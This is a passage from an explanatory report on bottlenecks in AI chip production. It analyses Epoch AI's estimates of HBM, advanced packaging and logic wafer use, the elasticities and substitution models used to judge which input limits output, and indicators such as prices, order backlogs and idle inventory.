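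### The shares, and why the packaging figure changed

Epoch AI found in March that, across all their chips, the four designers had used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. The packaging and HBM shares suggest a bottleneck, though a high share alone doesn't prove one.

The memory figure is the designers' share of HBM by value. Their share by gigabytes was probably somewhat lower, because Nvidia buys the newest type of HBM, which costs more per gigabyte than older types.

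On 8 May, Epoch AI gave the designers' share of packaging as roughly 80% to 85%. This differs from the March figure mostly because the two cover different periods. The May figure describes the market after TSMC had expanded and the squeeze of early 2025 had eased. It matches the quarterly estimates for the rest of that year. The share was close to 100% in the first quarter, which raises the figure for calendar 2025 to 87%.

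The March window starts two months before calendar 2025. It includes the end of 2024, when packaging capacity was almost fully used, but not the end of 2025, when more capacity was free. Applying the later quarterly shares to the March window gives about 89%.

A revision to Amazon's chip count probably explains the rest. On 23 March, eleven days after the first estimates came out, Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It had inferred the older count from the size of Amazon's data centres, and it based the new one on Amazon's own announcement. In the later estimates Amazon accounts for about 7% of packaging, so a count 1.8 times as high would have added five or six percentage points, more than enough to bring 89% above 90%. Epoch AI does not reconcile the two sets of figures in its changelog for the component data, which lists only the first release,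 so this explanation is an inference.

The logic share also fell between the two versions, from 12% to 10%. Here the change of window could account for nearly all of the drop. Twelve percent of the March supply is about 400,000 wafers, which is 10.5% of the 3.8 million wafers in the later estimates for calendar 2025.

### How the simulation handles uncertainty

Almost every input is an estimated range, which Epoch AI represents with a triangular distribution. The distribution has a lowest, a highest and a most likely value, and the probability falls in a straight line from the most likely value to each end. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the shares, and repeats the process for a total of 10,000 draws. One draw might combine a die yield of 52% with a packaging yield of 88% and HBM at $16 per gigabyte. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form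 the 90% interval.

Epoch AI finds that in about 5% of draws, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced. Almost no draws exceed packaging supply over the whole year, but many exceed it in the first quarter. These combinations of inputs cannot be right unless the designers were using up old stocks. Excluding them would lower the upper end of the range.

The simulation also draws each input independently, which makes the intervals too narrow if the errors are correlated. Suppose five chip types use equal amounts of packaging, and the estimate for each could be off by 10%. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the typical error in the total is only 4.5%. But TSMC packages all five, so misjudging how well its process works could shift every estimate in the same direction. The total would then be off by the full 10%, which is almost as much as the apparent slack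 in packaging for 2025.

The price of HBM causes a similar problem. The model multiplies gigabytes by a price to get the designers' spending, then divides by a world market that is already in dollars. If the assumed price is too high, the designers' share is too high by the same percentage. The price range for the B200's memory is $14 to $17 per gigabyte, with $15 most likely, so the top of the range is about 13% above the most likely price. If all HBM prices were that far above their central estimates, the designers' estimated use in 2025 would rise from $31.5 billion to $35.7 billion, more than the whole market. Most of the quarterly supply figures also rely on market share estimates from one company, Counterpoint Research, so an error there would affect many quarters.

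### Testing the yields

The die yields come from public reports and estimates, because TSMC does not disclose them. A formula called the Murphy model offers an independent test. It estimates the share of working dies from the die's area *A* and the number of defects per unit of area *D*:

Y = ((1 − e^(−AD)) / AD)²

*Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) uses this model with 0.1 defects per square centimetre to calculate the emissions from making AI chips. An 800-square-millimetre die covers 8 square centimetres, so AD is 0.8 and the yield is 47%. That is within the 40% to 70% range but well below the central value of 60%, which would require about 0.067 defects per square centimetre. Chip designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest, so the usable yield may be higher than the formula gives.

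At a die yield of 47%, the B200s would need about 136,000 logic wafers instead of 108,000. If wafer needs rose by the same proportion for every chip in the data, the designers' share of logic would rise from 12% to about 15%. A yield of 40% would raise it to 18%. No plausible die yield would bring the logic share close to the shares for packaging and memory.

Packaging yield matters more because it changes all three components. The memory for 1.6 million B200s costs $4.9 billion if packaging yield is 95% and $7.1 billion if it is 65%. *Embodied Emissions* assumes that 99% of attachments succeed, which gives a yield of about 90% for a package with two logic dies and eight memory stacks. A yield of 90% instead of 80% would cut the B200's use of packaging and memory by a ninth. Yields are most uncertain for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, because they use CoWoS-L, a newer variant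 of the packaging process. For the older CoWoS-S, Epoch AI assumes yields of 95% to 99%.

### Testing the sales figures and the missing inventories

Inferred sales can be badly wrong, as the Trainium2 correction showed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's revenue method gives 2.54 million. If the missing 460,000 were B200s, they would have needed about 36,000 more packaging wafers (6% of supply) and $1.7 billion more HBM (5% of supply). The method also overcounts previous-generation chips by about 300,000, which would offset part of this extra demand.

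For Google's newest TPU, uncertainty about price matters just as much. The central estimate is $12,000 a chip, but one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would have bought 50% more chips and used 50% more of each component.

A second difficulty is that Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips, so these do not appear in the two companies' accounts. In March, Epoch AI assumed that the companies' chips went straight into use, and acknowledged that this probably understated their consumption. The later version projects production for early 2026 and assigns part of it to late 2025. For Amazon, it extends growth of about 17% a quarter to reach 390,000 chips, give or take 30%. For Google, it starts from Broadcom's revenue forecast and gets 441,000, with an interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

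These projections cover chips on their way to a sale, but not memory that a partner has bought and put aside. Google and Amazon together used about 14% of the world's HBM in 2025, so an extra quarter's worth held by their partners would be 3% or 4% of the year's supply. TrendForce's estimates are consistent with such a stockpile. They put Google and Amazon's combined share at 17% and the total for the four designers at 95%, compared with Epoch AI's total of 90%. The two sources differ by only one point on Nvidia, whose inventories are public.

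Other estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of packaging in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. Its figure for Broadcom in 2025 is 96,000, against Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google's TPUs, though Broadcom also makes chips for other customers. SemiWiki's shares for AMD and Google are within a percentage point of Epoch AI's. But the model's capacity figures come partly from SemiWiki, so its agreement is weaker evidence than JP Morgan's.

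The packaging share still looks higher than it is because the supply estimate covers only TSMC's own lines, and other companies can also do this kind of packaging. The Taiwanese firm SPIL has a licence for CoWoS-S, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. IFP reports that the American firm Amkor was handling most of the packaging of H200s for China in early 2026. Chips packaged by these firms add to the designers' estimated use but not to the estimated supply.

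A paid alternative, SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, includes packaging by SPIL, Amkor, Samsung and Intel. SemiAnalysis counts each type of chip from orders for wafers, packaging and memory, then counts it again from shipments and reconciles the two. If it overlooked a packaging line, it should find that more chips shipped than its recorded capacity could produce. In the public data, the same error would only shrink the "Other" row, which a reader could easily mistake for a tighter market.

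## Putting elasticities on the arrows

A parts list can't show how many more chips the industry would make if memory output rose by a tenth. For that, the modeller has to put an elasticity on each arrow. In symbols, the elasticity of an output Y with respect to an input X is

ε = ∂log Y / ∂log X = (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y)

The symbol ∂ means that every other input stays fixed. The units cancel, so an elasticity can relate a number of machines at one end of an arrow to a number of gigabytes at the other. If Y = X^0.5, the elasticity is 0.5 at every value of X, and doubling X multiplies Y by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. In most relationships, the elasticity depends on how much of each input there already is.

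### Multiplying along a path and adding across paths

Take a network with three nodes: the EUV tools in use, HBM output and AI chip output. The tools affect chip output through memory, and also through logic wafers, which have no node of their own here. Suppose the elasticity of HBM with respect to tools is 0.3, that of chips with respect to HBM is 0.6, and that of chips with respect to tools is 0.1 when HBM stays fixed. (These numbers are invented.)

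One percent more tools gives 0.3% more HBM, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18% more chips. The direct arrow adds another 0.1%. The total elasticity of chips with respect to tools is therefore

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.28

This is the chain rule of calculus written in percentages. Cunningham and colleagues use it for networks of any size, multiplying the elasticities along each path and adding up the products. They apply the same rule to feedback loops.

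The elasticity on the direct arrow must exclude any effect that passes through memory. A modeller who put the full observed response of 0.28 on that arrow would count the memory path twice and get a total response of 0.46.

Multiplication also compounds errors. If a path has three arrows, each with an elasticity between 0.4 and 0.6, the product of the elasticities could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.22. If any elasticity on a path is zero, the whole product is zero, so extra EUV tools do not raise chip output through a branch that has slack.

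### Where the numbers come from

Some elasticities follow from physical ratios. If TSMC's packaging yield rises by one percent, the same number of package starts produces one percent more finished chips, so that elasticity is exactly one. The standard formula for dies per wafer gives an elasticity of about −1.2 with respect to die area for an 800-square-millimetre die. Its magnitude exceeds one because larger dies also waste more of the wafer's edge.

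A modeller can estimate an elasticity from historical data if one input changed while the others did not, or if the modeller can correct for changes in the others. Data from the AI boom rarely meet either condition. Elasticities for research inputs are similarly hard to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well AI labs can substitute computing power for researchers, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but the results were inconclusive.

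A modeller can also ask people who run the process. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. The same questions would work for a manager who plans chip production. Suppose the manager expects 10% more chips from twice the packaging, 20% more from twice the memory, and 90% more from twice both. The base-2 logarithms of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.9 give average elasticities of 0.14, 0.26 and 0.93. The first two add up to only 0.40, so the manager evidently thinks that each input raises output much more when the other grows too. The third question is the most useful because it reveals this.

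The remaining source is accounting data, which is often the easiest to get. Under certain conditions, the elasticity of output with respect to an input equals the input's share of total cost.

### Why a cost share can equal an elasticity

Suppose a firm wants to produce a given amount Y as cheaply as possible. It buys inputs X₁, X₂ and so on at prices p₁, p₂ and so on, and a production function F turns them into output. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on each input must add the same amount of output, since otherwise the firm could save money by moving a dollar from one input to another. For every input *i*, then,

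pᵢ = μ × ∂F/∂Xᵢ

where μ is the cost of one more unit of output. Multiplying both sides by Xᵢ gives the firm's spending on the input, and dividing by total spending gives the input's cost share:

Sᵢ = (∂F/∂Xᵢ)Xᵢ / Σⱼ(∂F/∂Xⱼ)Xⱼ

If returns to scale are constant, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, the sum in the denominator equals Y by Euler's theorem. The cost share then simplifies to (∂F/∂Xᵢ)(Xᵢ/Y), which is the elasticity. If the elasticities summed to 0.8 instead of one, each would be 0.8 times the input's cost share.

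Epoch AI has estimated the shares for the components of AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The designers' total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

| Component | Share, Q1 2024 | Share, Q4 2025 | Q4 2025 range, with all costs at opposite extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% | 54% to 73% |
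| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 9% to 22% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | 9% to 19% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 7% to 12% |

If we treat the late-2025 shares as elasticities, they imply that 10% more memory would have raised chip output by about 6%, and 10% more packaging would have raised it by 1.4%. Even across the widest range, memory has a much larger effect than any other input.

But the derivation assumes that the firm can buy as much of each input as it likes at the going price, which was not true of HBM. If a designer would pay more than that price but can't get more stacks, it values memory above what it spends, so the cost share understates the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when firms don't choose the cheapest mix, the shares still reflect what the firms believe each input contributes. This helps when buyers are mistaken, but less when they are rationed, because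 spending data don't include orders that suppliers turned down.

The derivation also assumes that the firm can vary its mix of inputs. A B200 has eight stacks of HBM, and Nvidia can't finish one with seven, however much it saves on other parts. While the design stays fixed, the scarce component has an elasticity of one and the others have zero, whatever they cost. If the price of HBM doubled, its share of cost would rise from 63% to 77%, but a given number of stacks would make the same number of chips.

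### How a constant elasticity hides a bottleneck

Many models keep each elasticity at its starting value. With two inputs, this gives the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = X₁^a × X₂^(1−a). It is easy to work with, but it puts no limit on how far one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function lets the modeller choose how replaceable the inputs are:

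Y = [a X₁^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−a) X₂^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

Both inputs and the output equal 1 at the start, and *a* is the first input's initial elasticity. The elasticity of substitution, θ, measures how far firms change the ratio in which they use two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by one percent. The function becomes Cobb–Douglas as θ approaches one and Leontief as θ approaches zero. In the Leontief case, firms need the inputs in fixed proportions, and the scarcer one alone determines output.

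Take two equally important inputs, so that *a* is a half, and set θ to 0.2. The inner exponents become −4 and the outer one −¼. If the first input doubles and the second stays at 1, output is

Y = (½ × 2⁻⁴ + ½)^(−¼) = 0.531^(−¼) ≈ 1.17

Output rises by 17%, compared with 41% under the Cobb–Douglas function. Each input's elasticity is its term inside the brackets divided by the sum of both terms. The scarce input's elasticity therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.531, or about 0.94, and the plentiful input's falls to 0.06.

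| θ | Output if one input doubles | Output if one input halves | Scarce input's elasticity after the other doubles | Most that unlimited amounts of one input can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | +41% | −29% | 0.50 | no limit |
| 0.5 | +33% | −33% | 0.67 | 100% |
| 0.2 | +17% | −41% | 0.94 | 19% |
| near 0 (Leontief) | 0% | −50% | 1.00 | 0% |

The versions with θ above zero all start with the same elasticity of 0.5, so they give nearly the same answer for small changes. They also agree exactly whenever both inputs grow at the same rate. A Cobb–Douglas model could therefore fit several years of balanced growth perfectly and still predict the next shortage badly. If wafer output quadrupled while memory output stayed constant, the model would predict a 100% increase in chip output, but if the true θ were 0.2, the increase would be only 19%.

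Adding paths still works with a CES function, as long as the modeller recalculates the elasticities as the inputs change. It fails in the Leontief case when the inputs are exactly in balance. One percent more memory or logic alone adds no chips, but one percent more of both adds one percent more chips, so summing the two separate effects wrongly gives zero. EUV tools feed both the memory and logic branches, so a model with fixed proportions should calculate output directly instead of adding up elasticities.

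### Evidence from the 2011 earthquake

Nobody appears to have measured θ for the parts of an AI chip. The best evidence from other industries comes from the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011. Demand for the affected goods did not cause the disaster, so cause and effect are much easier to separate than in a boom.

*Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) studied American factories with Japanese parent companies. When their total imports of parts fell, output immediately fell by roughly the same percentage. Parts from Japan made up around 22% of these firms' input costs, so if that share had been the elasticity, losing 10% of the Japanese parts would have cut output by only about 2%.

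Boehm and colleagues used these movements to estimate θ at 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and at 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firms' capital and labour. Firms without Japanese parents were somewhat more flexible, with values of 0.42 to 0.62 between materials. The factories barely changed their workforces, which counts against the other possible explanation for a one-for-one fall, that they freely cut back on everything else. The measure of output is weaker because monthly production data did not exist, so the study used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico instead.

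*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) traced the same shock within Japan, using a credit agency's records of who supplied whom for about half of the country's firms. In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms that bought from the disaster area, 2.8 points lower at those firms' customers, and 3.1 points lower at firms that sold to the area.

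The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, and their own slowdown would have reduced national growth by about 0.1 percentage point. In Carvalho and colleagues' model, which includes the effects along supply chains, the loss is 0.47 points. It falls to 0.21 when the model removes the links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

Carvalho and colleagues estimate θ between different material inputs at 1.18, slightly above the Cobb–Douglas value of 1 and far above the 0.2 found by Boehm and colleagues. Time probably explains part of the difference, because firms can find new suppliers and redesign products if they have long enough. Boehm and colleagues looked at the first six months, Carvalho and colleagues at a full year. A study of Indian factories by Peter and Ruane, which Carvalho and colleagues cite, found values of 4.7 to 8 over seven years. The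 three studies also cover different countries and types of firm, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time on θ.

For an AI chip, θ depends on which inputs the modeller is comparing. HBM from Samsung can replace HBM from SK Hynix once a designer has approved it, so θ between the two suppliers may well exceed one over a year. HBM and logic dies do different jobs, so θ between them is close to zero for a finished design and rises only when designers change how much memory each chip carries. The same arrow therefore needs different values in a quarterly model and a five-year model.

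### Hulten's theorem and large shocks

The link between cost shares and elasticities has a counterpart for whole economies. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a one percent rise in one producer's productivity raises total output by one percent times the ratio of that producer's sales to GDP. If the producer's sales equal 4% of GDP, total output rises by 0.04%. This effect doesn't depend on the shape of the network or the ease of substitution, because resources are already where they add most, and moving a few of them makes almost no difference to total output.

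*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with electricity producers, which each have sales of about 4% of American GDP. The theorem implies that losing a tenth of either would do the same harm. This seems doubtful, because few people would expect shops and factories to cope as well without power as without Walmart.

The theorem is correct for small shocks. For large ones, the sales share itself changes as the shock proceeds, and Baqaee and Farhi add a term for that change. If λ is the share and x is the change in the logarithm of productivity, then

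change in log Y ≈ λx + ½ (dλ/dx) x²

In a simple economy whose goods go straight to consumers, dλ/dx equals λ(1−λ)(1−1/θ) if workers cannot move between producers. With θ below one, this is negative, so the extra term makes losses larger and gains smaller. If workers can move freely, dλ/dx equals λ(1−λ)(θ−1). At θ = 0.2, the first version is five times the second, so letting workers move towards the shortage removes most of the extra loss.

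The correction is also inaccurate for large changes. In the example with two equal inputs and θ at 0.2, it predicts that doubling one input raises output by 11%, when the true figure is 17%. For a quadrupling, it predicts that output falls by 23%, which makes no sense. AI inputs can double within a year or two, so a modeller would do better to calculate the full CES function.

After a shock, a simpler method is to average the input's share of GDP before and after it. Baqaee and Farhi do this for the oil crises of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, which averages 4.7%. They estimate that oil supply fell 13% below its trend. Multiplying that drop by the 1972 share, as in Hulten's theorem, gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Using the average share instead gives 0.61%, about 2.6 times as much.

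The same averaging is harder to apply to HBM. When inputs are hard to replace, an input that becomes more plentiful than the rest should take a smaller share of spending. Memory output grew quickly in 2024 and 2025, yet its share of spending rose from 52% to 63%, probably because newer chips carry much more memory and needs grew faster than supply. Baqaee and Farhi note that changes in demand patterns can also move the shares, so a modeller who attributed this rise to a supply shock would misestimate the elasticity.

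Hulten's theorem also assumes an efficient economy, while Nvidia sells a B200 for several times what it costs to make. HBM is about half of a B200's production cost but less than a tenth of its selling price. Shares of component cost are better than shares of selling price for modeling how many chips the industry can make, because the profit margin is not an input.

### What this means for memory and EUV tools

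The table below shows how chip output would change under the CES function if the supply of one input halved and the others stayed the same. The shares for memory and packaging are Epoch AI's for late 2025. The 1% share for EUV capacity is an assumption, chosen to represent an input that costs little compared with the chips it helps to make.

| Input that halves | Cost share | θ = 1 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.03 |
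|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 63% | −35% | −44% | −49% |
| Packaging | 15% | −10% | −26% | −47% |
| EUV capacity | 1% | −1% | −3% | −42% |

Losing half the memory would be very damaging at any of these values of θ. A forecaster who doesn't know θ can use the cost share as a rough lower limit on the elasticity. The gain from adding memory is less certain. Doubling memory would raise output by 55% in the Cobb–Douglas case, but by only 25% with θ at 0.2, because logic and packaging would soon run short.

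The estimated loss from a shortage of EUV tools depends almost entirely on θ. The value of 0.03 is relevant because it measures substitution between materials and capital and labour, and an EUV tool is capital. But Carvalho and colleagues report that its confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.67. Halving EUV capacity causes a loss of 42% at the low end of that interval and about 1% at the high end. The earthquake studies can't narrow this range, so the modeller has to look at what would replace the machines.

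Manufacturers could make AI chips on older lines that print with deep-ultraviolet light. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued that this might work fairly well. Nvidia's A100, made on a 7-nanometre process, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a third as many as a Blackwell chip. Some of that gap comes from design improvements that Nvidia could also use on the older process. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis replied that peak operations understate the loss. Older processes fit less computing power on each chip, so a model has to run across more chips, and data move between chips far more slowly than within one.

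As evidence, Dylan Patel cited a roughly twentyfold gap between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations when they run certain large models at high speed, although their peak operations differ only two- or threefold. That is a good argument against relying on peak operations. It doesn't measure what is lost without EUV tools, because, as he acknowledged, both generations use the same process node. He also thought that chipmakers might turn to 7-nanometre lines if demand for computing power grew extreme enough. So θ for EUV tools is probably above zero over several years, but for a sudden loss of capacity the bottom row's largest figure looks much closer to the truth than its smallest. (A halt in ASML's deliveries would be less severe, since the machines already in factories would keep running.)

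Baqaee and Farhi add that industries tend to be hard to substitute for one another, while firms within an industry are often easy to replace. If Micron stopped making HBM, SK Hynix and Samsung could make up some of the loss. ASML has no rival that could do the same, so losing it would amount to losing its whole industry.

### Do the data exist?

In *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* (2026), Tom Hwang, an economist in the Canadian government, calls for an input–output model of AI computing power. Statistical agencies use such models to record how much each industry buys from every other and to trace how a tariff or shortage in one industry affects the rest. Hwang complains that nobody is building one for AI and proposes "compute accounts" modelled on national accounts.

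A reader commenting on Hwang's essay doubted that the data exist. The reader wrote that little is known about which companies rent which chips from which cloud providers, especially in China, about how many chips smugglers move, or about any of the elasticities of substitution.

How much the first two gaps matter depends on which outcome is being modeled. A model of Chinese developers' computing power has to include rentals and smuggling, but a model of world chip production hardly needs them, because a smuggled chip takes the same wafers and memory to make as any other. Hwang cites an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 and projects that smuggling could reach about 4% of American chip output in 2026. If that projection were off by a factor of two, the error would affect estimates of who has the chips but not of how many the factories made.

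For production, the core of an input–output table is a list of the inputs needed for each unit of output. Epoch AI's component estimates already provide this list for the main AI chips, but they stop at the finished chip.

Evidence from Japan also suggests that rough weights may be good enough. Carvalho and colleagues knew which firms traded with each other but not how much they bought, so they estimated the amounts from industry-wide tables. When they instead gave all of a firm's suppliers equal weight, their two estimates of θ hardly changed, from 1.18 to 1.16 and from 0.60 to 0.57. However, errors can cancel out across the hundreds of thousands of firms in their data. The AI chain has one maker of EUV tools and three main makers of HBM, so a single wrong number can change the result. Carvalho and colleagues also treat all supplier relationships as equally replaceable, and warn that the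 failure of a key supplier with no good alternative could do far more damage than their model predicts.

The reader's point about substitution is the hardest to answer, because sales data can't show how designers would respond to a shortage that hasn't happened. A modeller can still run the network with several values of θ and see which results hold. Memory remains important across those values, but the effect of losing EUV capacity changes by a factor of about fifty. That is a good reason to interview process engineers next about how much output they could keep with half the machines, before refining estimates of what the machines cost.

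## Finding which constraint binds

When a chip's design is fixed, output equals the smallest capacity. To use this *minimum rule*, the modeller must first convert every capacity to the same unit, usually finished chips per year, by dividing it by the amount each chip needs.

Suppose that in an invented industry there is enough logic for 20 million chips a year, enough memory for 12 million, enough packaging for 14 million, and enough power in data centres to plug in 15 million. The number of chips that go into use is then

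min(20, 12, 14, 15) = 12 million

Memory binds, and the other three have slack. If memory makers expand by 25%, there is enough memory for 15 million chips, but chip output rises only 16.7%, to 14 million, because packaging then binds.

The result also depends on how designers use the extra memory. If they put 25% more in every chip, there is still only enough for 12 million chips, and output does not rise. Something like this happened in 2025, when memory-heavy chips such as the B300 absorbed part of the growth in HBM supply, according to Epoch AI.

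Modellers should take the minimum across inputs only when all of them are necessary. Where a developer can choose between alternatives, they should take the maximum. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, uses both rules to find the largest training run that power would allow. A run spread over many data centres needs both electricity at each site and fast links between sites, so Epoch AI takes the smaller of those two limits. The developer could instead train at one very large site, so Epoch AI then takes the larger of that result and the largest single-site run.

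### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a constrained factor is the gain in output from one more unit of it. In the example, adding enough memory for one more chip raises output by one chip, so memory has a shadow price of one. Logic, packaging and power have shadow prices of zero. These values hold only until the next constraint binds.

| Output (millions of chips a year) | What has to expand to make more |
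|---|---|
| 12 to 14 | Memory |
| 14 to 15 | Memory and packaging |
| 15 to 20 | Memory, packaging and power |
| Above 20 | All four |

If memory makers doubled their capacity to supply 24 million chips and nothing else changed, the industry would make 2 million more chips and have spare memory for another 10 million.

A shadow price can also be measured in dollars. Suppose each chip needs 200 gigabytes of memory, and the designer earns $20,000 per chip after paying for every component. One more gigabyte makes 1/200 of a chip, so it is worth $100 to the designer on top of its price. If memory sells for $15 per gigabyte, the designer would gain from buying more at any price below $115. A gap like that would explain the reported offers to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

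When two inputs tie as the binding constraint, cutting either one reduces chip output, but raising only one adds nothing. Testing a network by cutting each capacity slightly in turn would therefore suggest that both inputs matter, while testing it by raising each in turn would suggest that neither does.

### The probability of binding

Nobody knows the capacities exactly, so the modeller can give each a range, simulate many draws, and note which factor is smallest in each draw. A factor's probability of binding is the share of draws in which it is smallest. The table shows the results for the same four factors, with every value in a range equally likely.

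| Factor | Range (millions of chips) | Midpoint | All independent | Memory high when packaging is low | All rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16 to 24 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory | 9 to 15 | 12 | 65% | 59% | 100% |
| Packaging | 11 to 17 | 14 | 17% | 27% | 0% |
| Power | 10 to 20 | 15 | 18% | 14% | 0% |

With independent draws, power is slightly more likely to bind than packaging, even though its midpoint is higher, because its wider range produces more very low values. Average output is 11.4 million, below the 12 million that the midpoints give, because a surplus in one factor can't make up for a shortfall in another.

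The probability of binding is also the average shadow price. One more unit of memory adds a chip in 65% of draws and nothing in the rest, so on average it adds 0.65 chips. The gain per unit is lower for larger expansions. Adding 3 million units of memory in every draw raises average output by about 1.3 million chips. Ignoring uncertainty would give an estimate of 2 million.

Correlation changes these numbers a lot. If all four capacities rise and fall together with investment, memory is the smallest every time. The chance of output above 14 million also rises from 5% to 17%, since high memory capacity no longer coincides with low capacity elsewhere. If memory and packaging instead compete for the same scarce equipment, one tends to be low when the other is high, and packaging binds more often.

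Epoch AI built such links into its 2024 model with a Gaussian copula, which correlates the draws without changing each input's own range. It set a rank correlation of 0.5 between the growth of data-centre power and the growth of GPU production, reasoning that companies that invest heavily in chips will also invest in power. It set a correlation of −0.7 between the length of training runs and improvements in GPU efficiency, because slow progress makes a long run more worthwhile. These values are judgements, so it makes sense to rerun the model with different values and check whether the likely bottleneck changes.

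Project planners have used a similar measure for decades. In a building project, the longest chain of tasks sets the finishing date, just as the smallest capacity sets output in a supply chain. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* defines a path's "criticality index" as the probability that it takes at least as long as every other path. That definition assumes that task lengths are independent. Soukhakian found in *A Generalized Algorithm to Evaluate Project Completion Times and Criticality Indices* that dependence between tasks makes the most critical ones very hard to identify.

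### Hard and soft constraints

The minimum rule requires the capacity that AI designers *could* get, which may be much more than they use. AI chips already used nearly all HBM and advanced packaging in 2025. But designers could still outbid phone and PC makers for logic wafers, so Epoch AI calls leading-edge logic a "softer constraint".

Confusing usage with capacity produces a false bottleneck. In the invented example, the industry makes 12 million chips, so it uses enough logic for 12 million. If the modeller enters 12 million as the logic capacity, logic appears to bind along with memory. Making the same mistake with packaging and power would make all four appear to bind.

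How much logic capacity AI chip designers could win depends on what they would pay. The two logic dies in a B200 cost Nvidia about $900, and the chip sells for at least $33,000, so doubling wafer prices would raise its cost by less than 3% of the selling price. Designers could therefore bid high for wafers, although TSMC's existing commitments to other customers would slow the shift of capacity to AI chips.

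Soft constraints become harder as AI buyers take a larger share of supply. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading-edge capacity and packaging were both tight by July 2026.

HBM supply is a less rigid constraint than AI chips' near-total use of it implies, because memory makers can switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. The total number of wafers is fixed in the short run, however, and Fortune (2026) reports that the three big producers have moved capacity to HBM, leaving less for everything else. Servers now account for 60% to 70% of memory demand, up from about 30% before the boom, so less capacity remains to convert.

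A constraint that is hard for the industry can also be soft for one company that takes a larger share of the chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects the major AI companies to take a larger share.

### Signs of a bottleneck

Companies rarely publish their capacities, so forecasters often look for indirect signs. One is the *share of supply in use*, which Epoch AI used to conclude that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks in 2025. This is reasonable evidence for packaging, because Epoch AI divides use by an estimate of capacity, and idle lines would lower the share. For HBM, it divides by the suppliers' sales, which exclude unsold memory, so AI designers could account for 90% of sales in a glut or a shortage. All three suppliers had sold out, which is better evidence that HBM was scarce.

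*Price rises* are a more direct sign of scarcity, but they can come from speculation. In December 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some memory prices had more than doubled since February and had attracted traders betting on further rises. Prices may also rise most in a market related to the constrained one. When memory makers move wafers to HBM, ordinary DRAM becomes scarcer, and a forecaster who looked only at prices might conclude that a shortage of ordinary DRAM was limiting AI chips. A seller with few competitors can also keep prices high without any shortage.

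*Order backlogs* exaggerate shortages because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, calls the excess "phantom orders". Suppose buyers want memory for 16 million chips and suppliers can provide 12 million, or 75%. If every buyer orders a third more to compensate, total orders reach 21.3 million, and the shortage looks like 9.3 million instead of 4 million. Suppliers can then fill only 56% of each order, which gives buyers a reason to inflate their orders again. Sterman adds that people in experiments place phantom orders even when they can gain nothing from them.

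Suppliers evidently worry that orders overstate demand. An executive at a component maker told Nikkei Asia that Nvidia's orders were about double those of 2025, then discussed the shortages that would follow "if the numbers are real" (KrASIA, *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil*). The three big memory makers have started asking customers to disclose their end customers and order volumes, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). The same article puts Samsung's DRAM inventory at about six weeks of supply, roughly half the usual level. Low inventory is better evidence of demand than orders are because the chips have left Samsung's warehouse, though customers may be storing some of them rather than using them.

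Goods tend to pile up just before a bottleneck, while the stages after it are partly idle. Idle capacity, such as a packaging line waiting for memory, therefore points to a shortage earlier in the chain, and unused chips point to one later in the chain. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reports. He blamed a shortage of finished buildings close to power.

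That is good evidence about Microsoft at the time, but other companies may have had powered buildings and too few chips. In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho and colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Stocks can also build up for reasons unrelated to capacity, as Nvidia's unsold H200s did when export rules kept them out of China.

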